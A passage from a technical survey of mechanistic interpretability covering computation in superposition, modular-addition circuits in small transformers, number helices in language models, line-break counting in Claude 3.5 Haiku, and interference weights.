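So far each input feature has had its own entry in the input vector. In a residual stream the features overlap, so each reading contains some interference. A neuron that connects to many features adds up the errors in all their readings, including those of absent features. The computation therefore requires more neurons, on the order of √m according to the paper's theorem or m^(2/3) according to its abstract, ignoring logarithmic factors.

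Several layers in a row create another problem, because the errors of one layer enter the next and can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore put a correction layer after each AND layer. It reads every feature again and adds the reading, with a random sign, to a small random set of sums. It then rounds each sum to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, using a staircase built from ReLUs. The step from 0 to 1 is

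3 ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3 ReLU(x − 2/3)

which turns 0.2 into 0 and 0.8 into 1. Rounding removes any error smaller than a third. It fails if many small errors add up to more than that, or if three or more present features push the same sum past 2. Both are rare when few features are present and each contributes to few sums. Rounding also requires features that are simply on or off, since it would destroy any meaningful value in between.

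These correction layers let a network with n neurons per layer imitate a logical circuit that handles about n^1.5 features at each step, on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the proof is only a sketch.

### Why computing takes more neurons than storing

If only a few of m′ features are present at once, a network can store them all with as few as on the order of log m′ neurons. Computing m′ features takes far more neurons. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a lower bound on the order of √(m′ log m′) for tasks that include computing lists of ANDs.

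The proof works by counting functions. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute any of N different functions, depending on its parameters. Each function needs a different setting, and B bits allow only 2^B settings, so the parameters must contain at least log₂ N bits. Now choose m′ pairs of features and require the network to output their ANDs in a particular order. There are m′! possible orders, and log₂(m′!) grows like m′ log m′. A square weight matrix for n neurons has n² entries, so n must grow at least like the square root of m′ log m′.

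For a million ANDs, log₂(m′!) is about 18.5 million bits. If the parameters are 8-bit numbers in one square matrix, the layer needs about 1,520 neurons.

The bound on bits still holds if the network is wrong on a fixed share of the inputs, as long as that share is below half. The proof then uses only orders that differ from one another on enough inputs that we can tell which order a network was set to compute despite its errors. Each test input contains exactly one of the chosen pairs, because otherwise a network that always answered 0 could have a low error rate.

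The most important condition is that the bound applies to a family of tasks, not to any single function. An architecture that must be able to produce every order needs that many bits, but one particular list of ANDs may need far fewer, so the universal AND layer of Hänni and colleagues doesn't contradict the bound. All the pairs of m features make about m²/2 ANDs, for which Adler and Shavit's formula would require more than m neurons. The layer can use fewer because it always computes the same collection. The readouts select and order the ANDs, and their weights don't count toward the layer's size.

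The bound on neurons also assumes a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the proven minimum with errors allowed falls to a constant multiple of m′ bits.

Under the original conditions, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Adler and Shavit conclude that a network's parameter count is a good estimate of how many features it computes, and that a model can be compressed only so far. Shi and colleagues point out that this limit applies only if the compressed model must still perform any task in the family. A compressed language model has to preserve just one function. Adler and Shavit suggest that the argument might extend to language models if training on differently shuffled versions of a text produced sufficiently different functions, but they don't prove that it would.

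They also describe a network that comes close to their bound, with on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons and no errors when at most two inputs are present. If an input takes part in only a few ANDs, the network assigns a random set of neurons to each of those ANDs and sends both of the AND's inputs there. An input that takes part in many ANDs gets its own random set, as in the universal AND layer. Allowing k inputs to be present multiplies the number of neurons by up to the order of k2ᵏ log m. For ten inputs, k2ᵏ alone is 10,240.

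### Fifty neurons for a hundred functions

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training produces them. In 2025, Braun and others trained a network that seemed to learn such weights. It had 50 neurons and 100 input features, each usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. For every input x, it had to output x + ReLU(x), with a residual connection supplying the x. With one neuron per ReLU, the network could have computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest, giving an average squared error of 0.083 per active feature. The trained network had a lower error, apparently because it computed all 100.

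Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The original network represented its inputs as random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. These directions were not quite at right angles, so the residual connection leaked a little of each input into the other outputs. The neurons therefore had to cancel the leaks as well as compute the ReLUs, which made their task equivalent to

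y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M mixes the inputs linearly. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage over the baseline disappeared for sparse inputs. A network trained with M also fell back to the baseline as soon as they continued its training without it. Random matrices in place of M gave a similar advantage, which grew with the size of their entries up to a point.

The experiments connect the advantage to the mixing term rather than to the 50 extra ReLUs, but they don't fully explain the trained network. A network that Bhagat and colleagues built by hand from M alone beat the baseline but did not match the trained network's loss.

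Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) revisited the problem in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removing the residual connection and M with it. The network still computed half of the 100 functions and ignored the rest when trained on squared error, but it computed all of them about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error.

Raising errors to the fourth power gives large errors much more weight relative to small ones than squaring does. Suppose a network can either compute one of two functions perfectly and miss the other by 1, or miss both by 0.75. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.125 in the second, so ignoring one function is better. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.63, so sharing is better. Every exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, gave a shared solution. The loss of the 50-function baseline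 was about 28 times that of the network trained on the fourth power. Allowing the baseline to add a constant to the ignored outputs reduced the ratio only to 26.

The solution assigns each feature a set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. A feature's input weights are about 0.34 to the neurons in its set and −0.02 to all the others. A positive feature activates the neurons in its set, and the ReLU sets the rest to zero. When the feature is negative, the ReLU sets the neurons in its set to zero, and the others receive only a small positive input. The output weights then read each feature from roughly the neurons in its set.

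To test this account, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim placed the activations that one feature produced on the neurons of another feature whose set was the same size. In every case, the second feature's output was the largest. They also replaced all the weights using only the list of sets and three numbers: one weight for neurons in a set, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. This raised the loss by only 13%. Newly designed sets worked as well, provided they overlapped little and used all the neurons equally, so the choice of neurons for each feature seems to matter little.

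Sharing neurons causes errors, because an active feature leaks into the outputs of other features that use the same neurons. The network limits this leakage by shrinking all its outputs to about 81% of their correct size. Some of the variation among the larger weights remains unexplained.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compared the two losses across 400 small networks. The interference in the best linear readout was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum with squared error, and almost exactly at the minimum with fourth-power error. Random directions also reach the minimum, so this result shows that the networks spread their features evenly, but not that they learned a special arrangement.

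The 2022 toy networks learned to store features in superposition when trained with squared error, but networks trained with the same loss on this task did not learn to compute in superposition. Whether training produces a solution in which features share neurons therefore depends on the task and the loss as well as on the number of neurons.

### Other solutions that training finds

Like the universal AND layer, the 50-neuron network gives each feature a small set of neurons, although it computes ReLUs of continuous values and has no correction layer. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the universal AND task itself, with the ANDs of all pairs of 100 features as outputs. Most of the experiments used 1,000 neurons and inputs with three features present. Each neuron in the trained networks instead had a substantial weight for every input, and its weights took only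 two values, typically around 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

For any two inputs, the neurons then form four groups according to their two weights. With an offset of 0.05 and no other features present, the activations are:

| x₁, x₂ | A: 0.1, 0.1 | B: 0.1, −0.25 | C: −0.25, 0.1 | D: −0.25, −0.25 | 4(A − B − C + D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
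| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND. Every neuron contributes to every AND, whereas only a few do in Hänni and colleagues' construction. Newgas gives an approximate argument that averaging over so many neurons leaves less noise from the other inputs. The networks kept this solution even when they had enough neurons to give each pair its own neuron. With ten or more features present, they began shifting to cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs and multiplying by 0.4.

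On other tasks, trained networks have more closely resembled the designed ones. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Adler, Alistarh and Shavit of small networks trained on particular lists of ANDs. The signs of the learned weights showed that these networks sent the two inputs of an AND to a shared set of neurons, as in Adler and Shavit's construction.

Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters*, trained a network to take the sum of a few tokens' vectors and give each of those tokens equal probability. The network learned a seemingly random set of neurons for each token, and gave a token a high score if its whole set was active. Occasionally the sets of the tokens in the input together covered an absent token's whole set, and the network treated that token as present too. The universal AND layer, by contrast, has small but constant interference. Gibson doesn't yet explain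 why the probabilities are so nearly equal.

All these networks are small, and researchers designed their tasks to encourage features to share neurons. Gibson knows of no evidence that language models use Bloom filters. Finding an AND in a language model with a probe would not show that the model computes in superposition, since even a layer of random weights makes every AND readable if it is wide enough. Hänni and colleagues point instead to GPT-2, whose output hardly changes when its activation vectors are changed slightly. They consider this weak evidence that the model corrects errors.

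## Algorithms traced through the weights: addition and line breaking

For a few tasks, researchers have traced a computation from the input tokens to the output. The most complete accounts are of small networks trained only to add. Accounts of language models leave more unexplained and depend more on activations.

### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Modulo 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 3 + 6 is 2 because 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out how it computes the sum.

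The network places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, where k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighboring numbers are. For p = 7 and k = 1, neighbors are about 51 degrees apart, so 3 is at 154 degrees and 6 is at 309 degrees. Their angles add up to 463 degrees, the same position as 103 degrees, where 2 is.

The activations contain the sine and cosine of each angle instead of the angle itself, so the network adds angles by multiplying:

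cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 3 and 6, the cosines are −0.90 and 0.62, and the sines are 0.43 and −0.78. The top line gives −0.56 + 0.34 = −0.22, the cosine of 103 degrees.

The network then gives every possible answer c a score, which is a sum over a few values of k:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. For p = 7, the scores depend on how far c is from that answer:

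| Distance from the right answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With k = 1 alone, the runner-up scores 0.62 of the maximum. With k = 1 and 2 together, it scores only 0.20, because a wrong answer that scores high on one circle scores low on the other. With p = 113, a single circle would give the runner-up 0.998 of the maximum, so the network needs several circles.

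### The evidence in the weights

Nanda and colleagues found the circles with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. They applied it to each row of the embedding matrix, which lists 113 values, one per input number. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had waves of substantial size, and the later parts of the network used five of those frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

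Multiplying the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding matrix gives the virtual weights from the 512 neurons to the 113 answers. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced this matrix with an error below 0.55% of its size. The neurons can therefore affect the answers' scores almost entirely through these ten waves.

To see what the neurons compute, the researchers ran the network on all 12,769 pairs of numbers and measured the neuron activations along each of the ten directions. Along the cosine direction for k = 14, for example, they were close to

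44.6 cos x cos y − 43.6 sin x sin y

which is almost a multiple of cos(x + y). Across the ten directions, such multiples explained 93–98% of the variance. When the researchers kept only these ten directions of the neuron activations, the loss fell by half. When they removed the ten directions and kept everything else, the network did worse than random guessing.

Knowing the algorithm also helped explain grokking, in which a network learns its training examples long before it can handle new ones. The network trained on 30% of the pairs and soon got all of them right, but it failed on the remaining pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the outputs at different points in training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, this hurt performance on the training pairs more and more, although the network was still failing on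 the others. The algorithm was therefore forming gradually. Accuracy on new pairs jumped later, as weight decay, which pushes weights toward zero, removed the memorized answers.

Other small networks learn the same kind of solution. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found it in a recurrent network and edited the weights to confirm that high accuracy depends on the frequencies. *Assign and Add* (2026) studied a transformer that adds numbers given either directly or through variables. The transformer uses attention scores to find the numbers, and an OV matrix and an MLP to add them. The input to each neuron almost perfectly matched a sum of two cosines, one for each number.

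### A second solution to the same problem

Attention can easily multiply two numbers, because an attention weight that depends on one can scale a value that depends on the other. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and fixed the attention in some of them so that both numbers always had the same weight. These networks still learned to add, but by a different method, which Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza. They call the method found by Nanda and colleagues the Clock.

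The Pizza method averages the two points on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies toward 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. The midpoint between 6 and 10 lies toward 8, directly opposite. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and every pair with that sum has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8. To find the sum, the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on.

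The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other. Both 5 + 11 and 1 + 7 have their midpoint at the center of the clock, though the sums are 4 and 8. The scores show this weakness as an extra factor:

score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The factor is 1 if the two numbers are equal and close to 0 if they are almost opposite.

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embeddings of a network with fixed attention, this formula explained over 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Accuracy fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero for certain differences between the two numbers. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

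Networks with more freedom to use attention tended to learn the Clock, and wider ones tended to learn the Pizza. But only about a third of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles. In networks with two to four layers, the share was 6–12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add. Finding the algorithm one network uses is therefore weak evidence about what another network does, even if both always add correctly.

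*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. Each circle narrows down the possible answers, and together the circles leave only one. In Marr's terms, the two kinds of network could then share an algorithm but differ in how they implement it.

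### How neurons double an angle

The midpoint between two numbers lies at half the angle of their sum, so a Pizza network has to double the angle. Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every input and found that it does this. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained how the MLP's weights double the angle.

Each neuron reads one direction in the plane of the circle and writes at twice that angle. Suppose four neurons read at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. They write at 0, 180, 0 (that is, 360) and 180 (540) degrees. If the midpoint is at angle t and one unit from the center, the ReLUs give a total output along the 0-degree direction of

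|cos t| − |sin t|

This equals cos 2t exactly at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. At 30 degrees it is 0.37, while cos 2t is 0.50. Midpoints on opposite sides of the center give the same output, as they should. Four more neurons at the angles in between approximate the sine, and adding neurons at more angles makes both approximations more accurate.

With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral that gives the doubled angle exactly. A trained network has finitely many, so its sum approximates the integral, with each neuron contributing something like a thin rectangle under a curve. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the angles at which neurons write were almost exactly twice the angles at which they read, and the sum came within 3–5% of the integral.

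They also explained why the Clock formula described the full network's scores better than the Pizza formula did, accounting for 98% of the variance compared with 86%. Most neurons also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one. This adds a term that is largest when the two numbers are nearly opposite, where the Pizza method is weakest. The combined scores therefore depend less on the difference between the numbers and look more like the Clock's.

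### Proofs from the weights

An explanation of a network's weights can also shorten a proof about its performance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small attention-only transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The QK matrix makes attention to a number about 3.4 times as strong as attention to the number one below it, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. The OV matrix then copies that number to the output.

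The simplest way to prove the accuracy is to run the network on all 16.8 million inputs, which takes about 140 trillion operations. This gives the true accuracy, which averaged 99.92% over 151 networks. Gross and colleagues proved an accuracy of at least 95.3% with about 34 million operations by using the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters and checking the QK and OV matrices separately. Proofs with about 2 million operations relied on more of the explanation but guaranteed an accuracy of only about 70%.

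The guarantees are lower because a proof must cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. In an ablation, replacing the unexplained part of a matrix with its average might have no effect, but a proof must still cover the case where all the unexplained parts push toward the wrong answer at once. Gross and colleagues identify the way these errors accumulate across components as a key obstacle to using such proofs on larger models.

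Yip and colleagues applied the idea to their account of the MLP. The curve under the rectangles has a known maximum slope, so the width of each rectangle limits its error. The widths come from the weights, so one short calculation can limit the error for every input without running the MLP. The error is guaranteed to be at most 48–70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. This limit is far above the actual error of 3–5%, mainly because the researchers don't know how to calculate efficiently how gaps and overlaps between rectangles cancel, but a limit below 100% is still informative.

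### Numbers on a helix in language models

Language models learn to add from ordinary text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models solve problems of the form a + b, with both numbers between 0 and 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% of them correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

The activation vector at a number's token was close to a weighted sum of nine quantities. One was the number itself, and the others were the cosine and sine of its position on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The number itself varies along a line, and a line combined with a circle forms a helix. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, and the one with period 2 tracks whether the number is even.

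To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a problem such as 31 + 5 and replaced the activation at 31 with the helix fitted for 42. They measured how much this raised the score for 47, the answer to 42 + 5. At the best layer, the average increase was 7.21 for the helix and 8.34 for the complete activation from the other problem. The nine directions of greatest variation gave 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial gave 3.09. The helix did worse than the directions of greatest variation on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

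In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the following steps:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token.
2. MLPs in layers 14–18 build a helix for a + b.
3. MLPs in layers 19–27, with help from a few heads, turn this helix into scores for the answer.

The model still solved 80% of the problems when the researchers fixed all but about 1% of the MLP neurons at their average values. Replacing the inputs to that 1% with formulas based on the helices preserved about 75% of the performance.

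Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into one for a + b. They suppose that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities, though a method closer to the Pizza algorithm would also fit much of their evidence. The helix for a + b had a weaker effect in Llama, possibly because its MLPs are gated.

### Many partial rules

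*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) offers a rival account in which a language model adds with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. Each heuristic is a neuron that responds to some pattern in the problem and promotes answers that fit it. For example, one neuron in layer 30 responds when the result is between 4 and 6, and promotes the tokens "5", "005" and "05". For 27 + 38, one neuron might promote numbers in the sixties and another numbers ending in 5. Neither neuron is enough to determine the answer, but 65 is the only number that both promote.

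The two accounts are partly compatible. A neuron that responds near one angle on the circle with period 10 also applies a rule about the last digit. The accounts differ over whether the model first computes the sum as a single quantity that later layers use. Kantamneni and Tegmark have evidence that it does, since their helix for a + b could stand in for much of the activation at the last token. They also allow that the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses at once.

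*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) also supports the idea of an intermediate sum. To find the month eight months after June, Llama 3.1 8B computes 6 + 8 = 14 using circles suited to decimal numbers, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it also has circles for months, where moving eight steps from June would lead to February. It treats days and hours the same way. The study found 28 neurons that write to the circles used for the sum, but it covers only one model.

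*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a test suggesting that the circles are only part of the mechanism. Llama 3.1 8B answered all such questions about months correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 36.3% overall for sums up to 96. Todd and colleagues then trained a small set of added weights to move the activations closer to ideal circles, without training on the answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, close to the 71.9% reached by ordinary training on the answers.

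Inserting the sharper circles from the trained model into the original one barely changed accuracy, which rose from 36.3% to 37.3%. Inserting the 16 directions in which the two models differed most, however, recovered most of the improvement. Training toward ideal circles must therefore have changed something else that the model needs, which the existing account does not identify.

### Counting characters in a line

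Many documents in a language model's training data have lines of limited width. Predicting where a line ends requires the number of characters already in the line, the number allowed and the length of the next word. The model has to infer all three, because its input consists of tokens rather than characters. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem. One of their prompts has a limit of 50 characters per line and ends with "element with atomic number 13, also called". That last line already has 42 characters, and "aluminum." with the space before it needs ten more, so the model should start a new line.

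After two layers, the model represents the number of characters since the last line break as a position on a twisting curve. Six dimensions account for 95% of the variation among the average vectors for counts from 1 to 150. Ten features from a sparse dictionary cover overlapping stretches of the curve, and the stretches get longer as the count increases.

Attention heads build most of the curve, and each makes only a rough estimate of the character count. In layer 0, a counting head attends to the previous line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens instead. Tokens average about four characters, so if a head attends to the line break for the first 8 tokens, its output over those tokens indicates roughly 32 characters. After that, its output indicates a larger number. The head's OV matrix also adjusts the estimate according to whether the tokens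 the head attends to are longer or shorter than average.

Each of these heads has outputs that lie almost along a straight line, but the heads switch at different points, so the sum of their outputs is curved. Estimates from five heads in layer 0 explained 93% of the variance in the true count, and 11 heads across the first two layers explained 97%.

### Comparing the count with the line width

The token for a line break carries the width of the line it ended, on a curve similar to the one for character counts. A "boundary head" compares this width with the current character count. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the directions for character counts by the head's query matrix and the directions for line widths by its key matrix. Before the multiplication, the directions for a count and an equal width had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. Afterward, the direction for each count was almost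 perfectly aligned with the direction for a slightly larger width.

To see why this helps, suppose both numbers lie on a circle with two degrees per character. A count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100. If the QK matrix rotates counts by 16 degrees, the attention score is highest when eight characters remain, whatever the width. This wouldn't work if each number were only a length along a single direction, because the dot product would be the count times the width, which would keep rising as the line of text got longer, without a peak near the end.

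One head cannot distinguish every number of remaining characters, since its output can be nearly the same with 5 remaining as with 17. The model therefore has several boundary heads that rotate the curve by different amounts. Each head's output lies nearly on a straight line, but together the outputs form a curve on which each number of remaining characters has a distinct position.

In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If they shared a direction, the model could not distinguish 8 remaining characters and a 10-letter word from 10 remaining characters and an 8-letter word. With separate directions, these cases are the points (8, 10) and (10, 8). The read direction (−1, 1) gives 2 for the first and −2 for the second, so a single direction is enough to decide whether to break the line.

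On real text, a boundary of this kind had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that 91% of the time, a randomly chosen place that needed a line break scored higher than a randomly chosen place that did not. Some of the errors came from the model's estimate of the next word rather than from the boundary.

### Changing the count and fooling the model

Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by editing activations. Removing the six dimensions of the count curve greatly increased the loss where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. In the aluminum prompt, they replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the average for other counts, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. Changing only the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. Editing the model's representation of the number of characters remaining had the same effect.

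The researchers also used these findings to fool the model with ordinary text. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to code, where it can make sense to start counting from the marker. When they inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line.

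Most of the 180 two-character strings tested reduced the probability of a line break only moderately. The few that reduced it most were mainly code symbols and separators, and strings that received more attention from the counting heads tended to reduce it more. This is good evidence for the account because the researchers chose "@@" by studying the heads, and the test required no edits inside the model.

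Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles a next word made of several tokens. They also didn't trace through the weights how it chooses the next word.

### The same curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the count curve in five families of models. Models that predicted line breaks well generally had a smooth curve, mostly in three dimensions. Larger models were not always more accurate. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7% of line breaks correctly, while the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%, so T-Tech suspects that the training data made the difference. The count was easiest to read in layers 3 to 18, later than in Haiku.

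These results are correlational. Every document also had the same line width, 150 characters, so the count alone determined how many characters were left in the line. The study therefore replicates the curve but not the comparison of count with width.

Bassi and Tomar looked for the twisting instead, by measuring how much each head's query matrix rearranges the distances between values, on a scale where 0 means no change. For code indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B and 0.21 to 0.33 in two Gemma-2 models. The Qwen heads that twisted most strongly kept the indentation levels in order. For number magnitude, Qwen's heads twisted almost as strongly but scrambled the order, so a high score doesn't show that a head is making a useful comparison. For bracket depth, all three models scored at most 0.13, probably because the bracket tokens already carry much of the information.

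Todd and colleagues found evidence that an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, uses the curve. The model initially missed the right place for a line break by 13.5 characters on average. Training only the shape of its count curve reduced this error to 7.3 characters, while ordinary training on the text reduced it to 4.6. The two methods were almost equally accurate when the model had five or more earlier lines to learn the width from.

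In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari (2026) followed the curve as it formed in a small transformer trained on text with one fixed line width. The curve emerged in an abrupt transition, just as the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training and did more damage as the curve took shape. During the transition, the attention weights changed mainly along a few directions. Chaudhari interprets this as an escape from a saddle point, a place where the loss is almost flat but falls in a few directions that training takes time to find. Smaller initial weights slowed the transition.

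### How complete the accounts are

The measures of success differ too much for a ranking, but the sources of evidence can be compared:

| Case | How much the account explains | Evidence from weights | Evidence from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 (Nanda and colleagues) | 95% of the variance in scores, over all inputs | Circles in the embeddings, ten output directions | Products of sines and cosines in the neurons |
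| Addition modulo 59 with fixed attention (Yip and colleagues) | The MLP's sum to within 3–5% | Angles each neuron reads and writes, proven limit on the error | Actual size of the error |
| Addition in GPT-J (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | About 75% of the performance of the most important neurons | Almost none | Helices, roles of heads and MLPs |
| Line breaking in Haiku (Gurnee and colleagues) | Most of the count and much of the final decision, with no overall figure | How heads build the count and compare it with the width | The curves, the final decision |

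The 95% figure for addition modulo 113 covers all of the network's behavior, since there are only 12,769 possible inputs, while the GPT-J figures cover only one of the many kinds of problem that model can be given.

Even the weight evidence for Haiku depends on activations. In the addition network, each column of the embedding matrix corresponds to a known number, so a Fourier transform of the weights was enough to reveal the circles. In Haiku, a boundary head's QK matrix does not by itself show that the head compares a character count with a line width. Gurnee and colleagues could see this only after running the model on text to find the directions for both quantities. Their early attempts with probes and patching made little progress, partly because they had not yet realized that the model stores the count and the line width separately.

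## Why single weights mislead, and models trained with few weights

A language model's weights are rarely enough on their own to explain how a computation works, partly because many of the virtual weights between features do nothing useful. Researchers have tried to identify these useless weights in trained models, and have also tried to train models with few weights.

### How overlapping features force weights to overlap

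Suppose a network should compute output features y from input features x as follows:

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

The entry Aᵢⱼ is the strength with which input j should affect output i, and most entries are zero. The network has to pass the features through a space with only d dimensions, so it computes

h = W_down x

y′ = ReLU(W_up h + b)

The virtual weights are U = W_up W_down. Each entry Uᵢⱼ is the dot product of row i of W_up, the read direction for output i, and column j of W_down, the write direction for input j. Ideally U would equal A. But every column of U is a weighted sum of the d columns of W_up, so at most d columns of U can be independent. If A has more than d independent columns, U cannot equal A.

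If each feature should only pass through unchanged, A has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With the three write directions at 120 degrees, U also has ones on the diagonal, but every other entry is −0.5, and those entries connect unrelated features.

In a large model, such connections can be both more numerous and larger than the useful ones. If a million input features and a million output features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a typical unwanted weight is about 0.016 in size. But there are 10¹² pairs, so the largest would be around 0.11, and more than a billion would exceed a useful weight of 0.05. Shrinking a large unwanted weight does little to reduce the training loss if its two features never matter in the same text.

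Olah and colleagues used this setup for their toy model of interference weights, and they give two definitions. One compares the observed weights with ideal weights, which the network would have if its features didn't have to share dimensions. Interference is the difference:

U = U_ideal + U_interference

The other definition asks how the loss changes when a single weight is removed:

ΔL(Uᵢⱼ) = loss without Uᵢⱼ − loss with Uᵢⱼ

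Under the loss test, a weight is real if removing it raises the loss by more than a small threshold, and interference otherwise. This can give a different result from comparing weights with their ideal values. If a weight should be 1 but is 0.7, the difference of −0.3 is interference under the comparison, but the whole weight would probably be real under the loss test.

Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a toy network from different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them.

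*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trained a method to rank the virtual weights in a similar toy network. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, as expected if some weights raise the loss. But a different method was best at recovering the known connections in A, so the weights that most reduce the loss are not necessarily the ones the designer put there.

### "IN" and "utions"

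A is known for toy networks but not for language models, so Turner, Wu and Batson used the loss definition in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). They studied a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code, with 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced the model's MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features plus a correction for the transcoder's errors, then multiplied out every path between tokens, positions, features and output scores.

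This produced about 331 million virtual weights. On the direct path, for example, the embedding and unembedding matrices have about a million entries each, but their product has one for every pair of tokens, almost 17 million in all.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. No other path supports "utions". The attention path favors "ely" and the MLP path favors "ATION", but the model still predicts "E" because "E" scores fairly well on every path.

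Turner and colleagues measured each weight in two ways. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output, whether for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a lists the weight's contribution to each token's score, Var_p is the variance of those contributions under the model's output probabilities p, and E is the average over the text. The formula approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight w that affects only the score of token j, it becomes

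effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where s is the activation at the weight's source. A weight of 4 toward a token with a probability of 0.00001 has an effectiveness of 0.00008 when s is 1. A weight of 1 toward a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08, a thousand times as much. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is ineffective in the same way, at about a thousandth of the effectiveness of the best weights from "IN".

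Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. For the same kind of weight, it is

helpfulness = E[log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · 1(j = t)]

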